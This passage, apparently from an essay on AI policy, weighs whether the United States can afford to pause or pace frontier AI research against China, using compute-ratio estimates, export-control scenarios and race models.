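Some people think the United States should run a stronger test. Writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race to superintelligence whatever happened, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

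A full pause would be a much clearer signal than a six-week delay at one company, because it would require such a large sacrifice that Beijing could hardly dismiss it as public relations. It would also be riskier. Roussel and colleagues found that a follower may race when the leader pauses, and Lifland's plan depends on Washington recognising this early enough to resume development.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

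Parrack answers Johnson's objection by arguing that the American lead consists mainly of computing power, which a slowdown would not use up. Parrack takes pacing to mean running research on frontier models below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute labs devote to it, without limiting how much people use AI.

Part of the argument for pacing is that it may slow the labs very little. OpenAI lost weeks or months to accidents in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. A slower pace would also give American labs time to protect themselves from spies. This matters because a lead is of little use if China can quickly steal it, and Parrack thinks the labs are not on course to keep out a foreign government.

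Parrack puts the American advantage over China in compute at about 9 to 1. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Speed rises more slowly than compute because researchers can't divide every problem into parts and work on them all at once. The two figures are consistent with speed growing as roughly the square root of compute, so doubling a lab's speed would take about four times as many chips.

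By that rule, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese lab, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% of its compute left for safety, security or customers. A lab that is ahead can therefore slow down a lot and still widen its lead, as long as its competitor doesn't get better at using chips.

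The United States would also have far more computing power for running AI. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research. If the United States has nine units and also uses half a unit for research, it has 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Several American labs would each want to do their own research, but even if three of them used half a unit each, the ratio would be 15 to 1. If the United States started with about seven times China's compute, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, the ratio after the three labs' research would be 11 to 1.

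Bauschard argues that a country can be ahead in one kind of AI and behind in another. China might release a slightly better model while the United States runs many times more AI systems in its companies and armed forces. Parrack estimates that the United States could then put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Four Chinese labs the size of the one in Parrack's comparison would together have slightly more compute than the American lab, and by the square-root rule would progress about 7% faster. American labs would have a huge advantage if they pooled theirs too, but Amodei expects some forms of coordination between them to be legally difficult. China's compute is currently scattered among competing companies, though that might change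 if an American slowdown gave Beijing hope of overtaking.

The second is that export controls might fail during a slowdown. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute fell from 9:1 to 2:1, the United States would have only three times as much left over as China, instead of 17 times. The Institute for Progress expects a ratio of about 2:1 for newly added compute if America exports many chips. Parrack's argument therefore depends on controls that Chinese officials resent. It also gets weaker the longer a slowdown lasts, because Huawei's output is growing.

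The third is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. If it slows down and misjudges the gap, it could find itself two months behind. If its compute lets it do research 1.9 times as fast as China, it would gain nine-tenths of a month every month and catch up in a little over two months. But that speed advantage depends on the two countries having equally good models, and China's would now be better. If AI is doing much of the research, those better models may speed China up enough to keep it ahead.

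A cautious government would allow for this by slowing down while still several months ahead and never letting the gap close completely. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower races until it catches up and only then holds back. If the United States always kept some lead as a margin for error, it might never find out whether China was willing to slow down with it.
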